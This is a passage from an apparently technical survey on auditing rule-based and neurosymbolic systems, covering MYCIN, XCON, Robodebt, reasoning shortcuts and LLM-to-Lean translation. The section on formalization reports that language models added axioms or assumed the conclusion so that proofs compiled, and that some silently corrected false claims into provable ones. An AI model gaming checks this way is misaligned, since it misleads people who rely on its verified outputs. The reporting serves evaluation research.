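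Auditors also need to interpret failures. In the SRL comparison, Eyeleng passed all 166 tests and the Comunica-based engine passed 154. All twelve failures were on invalid input that the engine should have rejected, and it derived the correct result in every test that required a derivation. Some of the twelve exposed ambiguities in the language's grammar or mistakes in the tests. An auditor should still investigate the rest, because an engine that accepts a malformed rule may run for months with a rule that doesn't do what its author intended, with no error message.

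For a high-stakes system, it makes sense to run the actual rule file through two independently written engines and investigate every difference in their results. Agreement is only moderate evidence that the engines are correct, since their developers may have misread a sentence of the specification in the same way.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

All of these checks assume that a person who reads a rule understands it. The best-known challenge to that assumption comes from MYCIN, a 1970s program that used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. William Clancey tried to reuse the rules to teach medical students, and in 1983 he published an account of what went wrong.

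One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the 1983 article, Clancey points out that the program doesn't contain the reason for it. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, because treating a child's possibly fatal infection matters more than preventing blackened teeth. A reviewer who sees only the rule can't tell whether it is missing an exception.

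Other rules contained assumptions that looked like medicine. One of them linked alcoholism to particular bacteria in meningitis, and had five conditions:

- The infection is meningitis.
- Only circumstantial evidence is available.
- The meningitis is bacterial.
- The patient is older than 17.
- The patient is an alcoholic.

According to Clancey, only the last of these conditions is the medical evidence. The first three set the context and control the order in which the program pursues its questions. The rule's authors included the age condition because they assumed that a minor isn't an alcoholic. All five conditions are written the same way. A gap check would report that the rule doesn't cover a 16-year-old alcoholic, but only the rule's authors could explain that they had never made a medical judgement about such a patient.

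The numbers were also hard to interpret. The rule's conclusion gave one bacterium a score of 0.3, which looks like a probability. Clancey found that the scores in such rules combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider the bacterium when choosing a treatment, so an auditor could not properly check the 0.3 by comparing it with hospital statistics.

Some of MYCIN's rules couldn't be understood alone. The program tried one rule about whether an organism needs oxygen only after all the ordinary rules on the subject, and that rule's first condition was that none of them had reached a conclusion. Adding an ordinary rule could therefore stop this one from applying. The meaning of terms also changed as the program grew. "Significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. When Clancey reorganized the rules, he needed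 many hours with the original authors to work out what the parts were for.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what every word of the tetracycline rule meant but not why the rule was correct. He came to think that transparency depends on how the design fits the practices of the people who use it, rather than being built into a representation. That seems right, but formal checks are still useful, because a solver can find two MYCIN rules that contradict each other whether or not anyone knows their purpose. The missing reasons matter most when comparing the rules with their source. This comparison is easier for traffic rules, because engineers can cite the law beside each one. MYCIN's rules mostly recorded what doctors knew from experience, so there was often no text to cite.

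### Thousands of rules that keep changing

A large set of rules is hard to check even when each rule is clear. The Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a program named R1, and later XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the program grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly twelve changed rules per working day. The rules also form more than 19 million pairs that could interact, too many for a reviewer to compare by hand.

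XCON performed satisfactorily but was hard to change, so the company designed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor. A rule set can evidently work well and be readable line by line, yet become too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Solvers help with part of this, since an engineer can use them to recheck the rules for contradictions and required properties after each change, but somebody still has to compare each changed rule with its source.

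### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The system applied fixed business rules, and its central rule was simple. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't explain a discrepancy, the government raised a debt.

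Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a student benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax records show $13,000 for the year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it wrongly counts $500 of unreported income in every fortnight of study, although the student owes nothing.

This rule would pass most of the checks on a rule set because it doesn't contradict itself, gives a result for every pair of incomes, and has no unreachable parts. But it fails the comparison with the source text. Victoria Legal Aid's *statement of agreed facts* from a Robodebt case records that payments of Austudy, one such benefit, depend on a person's income in each fortnight. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia declared that debts were not valid if they relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person probably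 earned a constant fortnightly income. To be lawful, the rule needs a condition requiring such evidence, and the program didn't have one.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, on top of $112 million from 2021, and referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

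People did read the Robodebt rule and find its fault, so the case doesn't simply show that readable rules fail. The 2026 judgment quotes the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, which found that government lawyers had raised the problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. Policy advice from the same time stated that averaging did not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued.

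The error was easy to find because the rule was readable, but the people who found it had no power to stop the program. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also called for every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law. An auditor of any rule-based system can similarly ask for the legal advice on the rules and a record of who received it and what they did about it.

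Robodebt went wrong because the program treated an average over a longer period as a person's income for a fortnight. The comparison itself was reasonable, since a person whose actual income in a fortnight was higher than the reported figure may well have received too much. Even if an auditor had proved that the program always compared the two numbers correctly, the student in the example would still have received a bill.

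## Checking that the symbols mean what their names say

People could find the Robodebt mistake by reading the rule, but reading the rule file won't reveal that a concept extractor has attached a name to the wrong thing, because training determines what each symbol stands for. Engineers usually train the extractor only on images and correct decisions, since it is expensive to have people mark every pedestrian and traffic light. The name "red light" labels one of the network's outputs but has no influence on that training, so the output may end up responding to something else.

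### When "red light" also covers pedestrians

Marconato and colleagues describe a car whose red-light symbol turns on for pedestrians as well as red lights. Suppose its pedestrian symbol never turns on. The table shows what the car does under the running example's rule, and what it does in an emergency under the repaired rule, which requires it to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, or a red light and no emergency.

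| On the street | Symbol reported | Ordinary decision | Correct? | Emergency decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | Go | Yes | Go | Yes |
| Red light | red light | Stop | Yes | Go | Yes |
| Pedestrian | red light | Stop | Yes | Go | No |
| Both | red light | Stop | Yes | Go | No |

In ordinary traffic the confusion never changes a decision, because either symbol is enough to stop the car. If the engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, only the pedestrian symbol can stop the vehicle during an emergency. That symbol never turns on, so the ambulance drives at people on the crossing. The rule is right, the solver applies it correctly, and a checker would accept a certificate for each decision.

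This is a reasoning shortcut. To define it formally, let g be the true symbols of a scene, α(g) the symbols that the extractor reports for such scenes, β the rule layer, and β* the correct decision. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn it and

$$\alpha \neq \mathrm{id} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{ for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)$$

The first condition means that the extractor gets at least one combination of symbols wrong (id is the mapping that gets them all right). The second means that the decision is still correct for every combination in supp(G), the set of combinations that occur in the training data.

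Even the small driving task has many shortcuts. Its rule gives "stop" for six of the eight symbol combinations and "proceed" for the other two. The decisions are all correct as long as the extractor reports any of the six "stop" combinations for each scene that requires stopping, and either "proceed" combination for each of the others. That allows 6^6 × 2^2 = 186,624 mappings, only one of which is intended.

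Counting correct decisions can't distinguish these mappings. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training objective depends only on the total probability of the symbol combinations that give the correct answer. Moving probability from one such combination to another doesn't change the objective. Testing on fresh images can't distinguish the mappings either if the test scores only decisions and the images show the same combinations as the training data.

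For some purposes this doesn't matter. Marconato and colleagues note that a system with a shortcut can be just as accurate as one without, and its decisions still comply with the rule as applied to its symbols. The shortcut causes problems when somebody changes the rule, reuses the symbols in another system, or relies on the log. For example, after correctly stopping for a pedestrian, this car would log a red light as the reason.

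### Sixty ways to read four digits

Researchers often study shortcuts with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The system takes two images and has to output the sum of their digits. The extractor assigns a digit to each image separately, and the rule layer adds the two digits. The training data doesn't label which digit each image shows.

Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six pairs add up to 5. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the data. Only one is the intended reading; the other 59 are shortcuts. For example, the extractor could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would get both training sums right, but for a 4 and a 2 it would answer 7 instead of 6.

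Requiring different digits to get different readings would still leave 36 possibilities. More data, more tasks or a few digit labels reduce that number much faster, assuming the extractor reads every image of a given digit the same way.

| What the training data contain | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The two sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
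| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| The two sums, the two products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums and a label on one image of a 4 | 6 |
| The two sums and labels on one 4 and one 3 | 1 |

The example 5 + 5 = 10 is useful because it has only one unknown, so the extractor must read 5 correctly. The first sum then determines 4. Adding the example 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, which in turn determines 2.

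The row with the products shows four possible readings for these two training pairs, whereas Marconato and colleagues write that sums and products together leave only the intended one. The extra readings arise because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither their sum, 9, nor their product, 20, and swapping 3 with 2 changes neither their sum, 5, nor their product, 6. Symmetries like these are easy to overlook, which is a good reason to have a program count the readings.

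### Symmetries that more data can't remove

Two more sums were enough in the digit example. In the driving example, all 186,624 mappings would still fit even if the training data included a million photographs of every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the rule doesn't distinguish between a pedestrian and a red light.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Even if the training data contain all four pairs of bits, 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the extractor has to read each bit separately with the same network, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. No amount of data removes it, because flipping both bits never changes whether they differ.

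Sudoku has a similar symmetry. A board is valid if no digit repeats in a row, column or block, so a valid board stays valid if its digits are consistently renamed. A board with four digits has 24 possible renamings, including the correct one.

Checking for symmetries by swapping two names at a time can miss some. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and rules requiring each output to be one step after the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, but all the rules still hold if 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0.

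An additional rule can remove some of the symmetry. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving rules that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data include scenes with a pedestrian beside a green light, a car that reports a red light for every pedestrian then breaks this rule. The new rule reduces the number of mappings that fit from 186,624 to 4^4 × 2^2 = 1,024. One of the remaining mappings still reports pedestrians as red lights but never reports a green light, which it can leave out because the decision rule doesn't use green lights. This remedy isn't available for digit addition, because adding a rule to arithmetic would change the task.

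### When correct answers do guarantee correct symbols

Marconato and colleagues review two groups of theoretical results on when an auditor may infer correct symbols from correct answers. One group concerns identifiability, which is whether a system with the best possible score on unlimited data must have learned the intended symbols. It must have if there are no definite shortcuts, meaning shortcuts that always turn a given true combination of symbols into the same reported combination.

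The result assumes that each image determines its true symbols and that each combination of symbols determines one answer. It also assumes that the rule layer becomes less confident when the extractor splits its probability between combinations with different answers, as a DeepProbLog-type layer does. If there are no definite shortcuts, there are also none that mix several readings, so auditors do not have to examine the infinitely many possible mixtures.

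The other group comes from statistical learning theory and compares the error in the answers with the error in the symbols. If an answer in the training data can follow from more than one combination of symbols, a flexible extractor can have no error in its answers and an arbitrarily large error in its symbols.

Low answer error can guarantee low symbol error when one network reads each of k objects separately and the rule gives different answers for k copies of one symbol and k copies of any other. Addition meets the second condition, since two 3s make 6 and no other pair of equal digits does. XOR fails it, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When both conditions hold, the symbol error is at most about the k-th root of the answer error, up to a constant factor. With two digits, an answer error of 1% therefore limits the symbol error only to about 10%, so even in this favourable case,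 accurate answers are fairly weak evidence that the network reads the symbols correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the car, because a street scene doesn't come divided into separate objects.

### Searching for shortcuts before training

An auditor can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network, because whether they exist depends on the rules and on which combinations the training data contain. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that writes the conditions on the mapping α as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Trying every mapping soon becomes impossible as symbols are added, since three yes/no symbols already allow 8^8 mappings, or about 17 million.

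Takemura and colleagues test whether any reading of the symbols other than the intended one fits the rules. They give a solver the rules, exclude the intended reading and have the solver search for another. If it finds one, the rules leave the symbols ambiguous. Showing that no other reading exists is, in the worst case, as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

They ran the test on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for studying reasoning shortcuts. It includes arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles with coloured shapes, and driving. The last column shows how many symbols their repair program had to fix by hand before only the intended reading remained.

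| Task | Symbols to ground | Shortcuts found | Shortcuts if no two symbols may share a meaning | Symbols fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
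| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The search stopped at 10,000, so the true numbers may be far higher. In BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, the program had to fix all 21 symbols, so the rules it worked with did not settle even the last one. Takemura and colleagues represented the driving and shape tasks with only two to eight made-up samples each. A full training set would rule out more readings, so these counts are upper limits on the number of shortcuts of this type.

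A result of zero also depends on assumptions about the system. The zeros for MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math hold only if something in the system prevents two symbols from sharing a meaning. The test also considers only consistent renamings of individual symbols, so it finds one shortcut for XOR, whereas an extractor that reads both bits at once has 15. To keep the formula manageable, countrss makes a similar assumption. An auditor who gets a result of zero should check whether the real extractor handles each object separately.

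### Measuring the symbols of a trained system

Once a network exists, the most direct check is to have people label a sample of images with the true symbols, without seeing the network's output, and then compare their labels with that output. A confusion matrix, which is a table of true symbols against reported ones, would reveal the faulty car's error because its pedestrians would all appear in the column for red lights.

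The auditor needs plenty of images with a pedestrian and no red light, and more generally of every pair of situations that the rule treats alike. If most pedestrians in the sample are crossing in front of a red light, the red-light symbol is correct in those images and the confusion barely shows. If the extractor makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen images of one kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on images of that kind is below 1%.

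Researchers also report concept collapse, the share of possible symbol values or combinations that the extractor never outputs. An extractor that uses only three of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.7. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, since an extractor that swaps 0 and 1 has no collapse.

Galván-López and colleagues report both symbol accuracy and answer accuracy for three tasks, averaged over ten training runs. Their baseline searches among the symbol combinations that fit each answer, guided only by the network's predictions. The other two methods also use one labelled reference image, called a prototype, for each symbol value.

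| Task | Method | Symbols correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | Baseline | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Visual Sudoku | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Visual Sudoku | Prototypes with search | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Baseline | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Prototypes with search | 96.4% | 93.0% |
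| Kand-Logic | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Kand-Logic | Prototypes with search | 90.3% | 81.6% |

In the Sudoku task, the system decides whether a four-by-four board is valid. The baseline judged 75.8% of the boards correctly but read fewer than a third of the digits correctly, and random guessing among four digits would get a quarter. An auditor who saw only the board accuracy would not know that the digit readings in the log were little better than guesses.

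Testing a model on new combinations can reveal a shortcut by making its answers wrong, as MNIST-EvenOdd shows. The digits in each training pair are both even or both odd, and each test pair has one of each. The baseline's readings of the digits don't carry over to the mixed pairs, and its sums are almost always wrong. A comparable test for the car would use combinations of objects that weren't in the training data.

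Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With prototypes and the Semantic Loss, digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, because some runs learned shortcuts and others didn't. Evidence about a training method therefore can't replace measuring the particular network in the car.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to have people label the symbols in a set of images, then train the network with a penalty for each symbol it gets wrong. In the worst case, engineers need labels for every combination of symbols, or about 2.1 million for 21 yes/no symbols. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models still get some basic visual concepts wrong.

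Labelling only some of the symbols can achieve little. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, labelled every 4 and 9 in the MNIST-EvenOdd training data, but DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was still only 0.01. When they added a term that encourages the network to use all its symbols, the score rose to 0.96. With the Semantic Loss, the same labels and added term reached only 0.31.

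Training on several tasks at once requires correct answers for every added task, but no symbol labels. The benefit depends on which tasks the engineers choose. In the digit table, learning which digit is larger left 15 readings, learning the products left four, and learning both left one. For a car, the emergency rule could be an added task, because it forces the extractor to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. The training data would have to include emergencies with pedestrians on the road, presumably simulated.

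Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a position in space, and a symbol's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that symbol becomes. Each training step then depends on resemblance to the labelled examples as well as on the rule. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, if images of different symbols form separate clusters, one labelled example per symbol value removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image.

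On MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's digit accuracy from 8% to 97%. Ordinary pretraining on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached only 64%. But on Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, the F1 score for the symbols fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one symbol value had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The results on real driving images are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from BDD-OIA with all 21 symbols, a total of 2,646 yes/no judgements. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols from 0.08 to 0.16 and lowered collapse from 0.82 to 0.35. The improvement in collapse is clear, but the F1 scores had standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, and even 0.16 is far too low to rely on the symbols. Street scenes contain many objects at once, so the images probably don't form the separate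 clusters that the proof assumes.

As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more BDD-OIA images without symbol labels, the standard system's symbol score fell, but the version with prototypes did not show the same drop. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives BDD-OIA results for four remedies, including symbol labels and prototypes. None of them prevented all shortcuts, so the success on digits does not yet transfer to driving.

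An ensemble flags shortcuts but doesn't remove them. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called *bears*, which trains several extractors, typically five to ten, and rewards them for solving the task with different symbols. Suppose a scene contains only a pedestrian, and one extractor reports a red light while another reports a pedestrian. Both lead to "stop", so the decision stays certain, but averaging their outputs gives each symbol a value of 0.5. If the extractors agree on green lights, that symbol keeps a confident value. Engineers can then focus their labelling on the uncertain symbols.

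A single extractor usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because most designs treat the symbols as independent. If it gave the pedestrian and the red light probabilities of 0.5 each, it would give a street with neither a probability of 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would drop to 0.75. Training on correct decisions penalizes that drop, which pushes the extractor towards false confidence. A value of 0.99 for "red light" is therefore not evidence that the symbol means red light. Agreement between the members of an ensemble doesn't prove it either, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

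### Symbol correctness and valid explanations

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) names the property that all these measurements assess. A system is symbol correct on an input if the symbols it passes to the rules match the true ones, and output correct if its final answer is right. If the rules are right, symbol correctness implies output correctness. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, the XOR system that flips every bit is output correct on every input but never symbol correct. Training on answers alone can't guarantee symbol correctness for every set of rules.

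An explanation is valid only if its symbols are correct. Suppose an addition system is given images of a 3 and a 5 and explains its answer as "4 + 4 = 8". The arithmetic and the answer are correct, and the explanation accurately records what the rule layer did, but it is a bad explanation of this input because neither image shows a 4. If the engineers replaced addition with subtraction, the same misreading would make the system answer 0 instead of −2.

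Proofs about the rules also depend on symbol correctness. Bembenek and Murray point out that without it, a proof that a sum is at least as large as either digit covers only the digits the system perceived.

The definition applies to one input at a time, so an accident investigator can check it by comparing the logged symbols with the recorded image.

Keeping the rules in a separate program doesn't make the symbols more accurate. Marconato and colleagues show that the definite shortcuts depend on the task and on what the extractor can learn. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning therefore all have the same ones, and the Semantic Loss behaves much the same in practice. The separate design does expose the named values that enter the rule, so a person can check them against the image. With the Semantic Loss, confirming the pedestrian symbol reveals less about why the car stopped,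 because the decision doesn't have to depend on that symbol. In either design, people have to supply the true labels, because the rule file contains the word "pedestrian" but no description of what a pedestrian looks like.

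## Checking translations between language and logic

Symbols can also come from text. In Pan and colleagues' system, a language model translates sentences into logic for the solver. The auditor then has to check how the model translated each sentence, which is easier in one respect because the auditor can read the same sentence.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides systems that combine a language model with a solver into three stages. In formalization, a model translates the question into a formula. In decision, a solver returns a verdict on the formula. In narration, a model turns the verdict into the answer the user reads.

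Suppose an engineer asks whether the rules ever let the car go while a pedestrian is on the crossing. The model writes a formula meaning "the rules hold, there is a pedestrian, and the car goes". If nothing can make the formula true, the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), with a certificate that a simpler program can check. The model then reports that the rules never allow it.

The certificate proves that this formula is unsatisfiable, so it covers only the middle stage. If the model had written "there is a pedestrian, the light is red, and the car goes", the certificate could be just as valid, but the formula would express a narrower question than the engineer's. The certificate also does not constrain what the model writes in its report.

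### Error induction, silent correction and semantic drift

A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the original text. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a well-formed translation can be unfaithful. It studies translations into Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a program can check.

Error induction turns a valid claim into a false formula. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret Lean-checked proofs, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because it covers the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

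In silent correction, the translator turns an invalid claim into a true formula. Cornish and colleagues took a correct reasoning step involving 3ˣ = 5 and made it wrong by changing 45 to 51. Kimina, a small model trained to write Lean, made x a natural number when it translated the altered step. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the original step, it correctly made x a real number.

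Semantic drift covers the remaining cases, in which the formula has the correct truth value but differs in meaning from the original statement. For example, a system might translate "the sum of any two even numbers is even" as "2 + 2 is even".

A proof can expose the first two failures if somebody already knows whether the original claim was valid, but it can't expose semantic drift. Rules such as "stop at a red light" are requirements, which are neither valid nor invalid, so most mistranslations of traffic law are closer to semantic drift. An auditor has to find them by comparing the meaning of each rule with that of its translation.

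To measure the other two failures, Cornish and colleagues collected 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as correct, and used a language model to make an invalid version of each. Eight systems translated both versions, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the translations. The failure counts are minimums because the program sometimes could do neither.

All four models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel preserved correct steps best of the four, but it had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four datasets, probably because its training rewarded statements that have proofs. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors less often.

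Silent correction is sometimes welcome. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted in English and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translated into Lean. The mathematicians noticed only after Aristotle had finished that a function in the draft lacked a property the proof needed. They translated the Lean proof back into English and found that Aristotle had substituted a function that worked. The theorem was correct, but anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence for the English draft would have been wrong. An auditor who formalizes a system's stated reasoning to check it could make the same mistake.

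### Proofs that compile from the wrong premises

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for unfaithful translations of 303 logic problems. Each problem has several premises in English and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. The models had to invent every symbol and axiom, because no library defines terms such as "advertises cleverly".

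The study used two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When one model wrote both the translation and the proof, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs. When the models could choose which answer to prove, they were right in 85% to 87% of the accepted cases on one set of problems and 70% to 72% on the other. Kim and colleagues suspected that models might distort the premises to get a proof accepted, but they found no systematic evidence of this. When told to prove a wrong answer, the models usually reported failure.

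Compilation did not catch every error. In one problem, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max", which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. The proof compiled, but the model answered "true" when the correct answer was "false".

In the other problem, a premise stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs another rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already named the event, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula and the proof was trivial. The answer, "true", matched the answer key, so an accuracy test would have counted this as a success. Kim and colleagues used a second language model to judge the translations, and it missed the fault in both problems.

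Separating the tasks changed the errors but did not remove them. In this version, the model first wrote the formulas, and a second call had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it assumed the conclusion. An auditor can catch this by comparing the formulas before and after the proof, and engineers can prevent it by having a program reject any change. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas. Its errors were already in the translation, so this comparison would not reveal them.

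Repeating the translation also shows whether it is consistent. With the tasks separated, only about 70% of the problems in the larger set received the same answer in all three runs, partly because the models translated the same sentence in different ways. For example, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

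An auditor can also ask the system to prove a conclusion and then, separately, its opposite. If both proofs succeed, either a translation is wrong or the premises contradict each other. In the larger set, most cases where both proofs succeeded came from faulty problems, such as one whose premises stated both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. An auditor checking a company's rule book would also want to find contradictions in the source.

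### Translating Texas law there and back

None of these checks compares the formula with the original text directly, and for most laws there is no correct formula to compare it with. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried a method that doesn't need one. They applied it to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. For each rule, the procedure is:

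1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary of symbols.
2. In a separate call, the model sees only the formula and translates it back into English.
3. In another separate call, the model translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If there isn't one, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.
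5. If the formulas differ, a model examines all four texts and names the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and checks again, up to three times.

Amrollahi and colleagues also needed a measure of meaning that didn't depend on the solver, so they used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as drifting if the two seemed unrelated or contradictory.

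| Rules | Translating model | Passed without repair | Passed after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

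The drift columns show results after repair. Rules that failed drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, so passing is evidence of faithfulness, though not strong evidence.

Drift appeared in about 15% of the passing rules both before the repairs (39 of 258) and after them (57 of 378). If the repairs had only forced the formulas to agree, drift should have become more common among the passing rules. The measure is noisy, but on this evidence the repairs increased the number of passing rules without making a pass less meaningful.

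Repair depended heavily on finding the faulty step. GPT-5.2 located the fault in the first translation in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses, each of which meant redoing every step. When Claude made the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the pass rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

In a small human check, one of the study's researchers compared 25 formulas with the original law without knowing which had passed. The researcher judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful, and found minor faults in the other four. If passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a difference at least this large in favour of the passing formulas would still occur by chance about one time in five. The result also suggests that many failing formulas are faithful and that the error came later in the loop.

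### Why two matching formulas can share an error

Suppose the rule is that a driver must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves the car through. In the first step, the model leaves out the officer and writes "if the light is red, stop". The back-translation is "a driver must stop at a red light", which accurately describes the formula. The third step produces the same formula again, and the solver correctly reports that the two are equivalent.

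The method misses the error because, after the first step, it uses the original rule only if the formulas differ. A match shows that the model can translate its own formula into English and back. A match is still some evidence that the first step was correct, presumably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that no repair method could fix. These rules typically had exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on another value, or ideas missing from the vocabulary.

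Independent translations can also agree on a mistake when the list of symbols is incomplete. If the list has no symbol for a police officer, two different models working from the original text may both drop the exception for police officers.

A person can catch errors that the solver can't by comparing the back-translation with the original rule. A traffic lawyer would notice the missing officer without knowing any logic. The roundtrip makes this comparison more useful because a match is evidence that the back-translation describes the formula fairly. Without the roundtrip, the model might have corrected a fault in the back-translation that remains in the formula.

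Test cases also help. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical problems in Lean, reports that 36.4% of the collection's 7,559 statements are tests and basic facts that help confirm that the definitions behave as intended. The equivalent for the red-light rule would be a list of situations with outcomes that lawyers have agreed on. The list would include a situation with a police officer, which the formula above would get wrong.

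### Reporting the verdict

The system's answer can be wrong even when the formula is faithful and the verdict is correct. In the pedestrian example, "unsat" is the good result, because it means the solver found no way to break the property. A model that writes the report could easily describe it as a failure.

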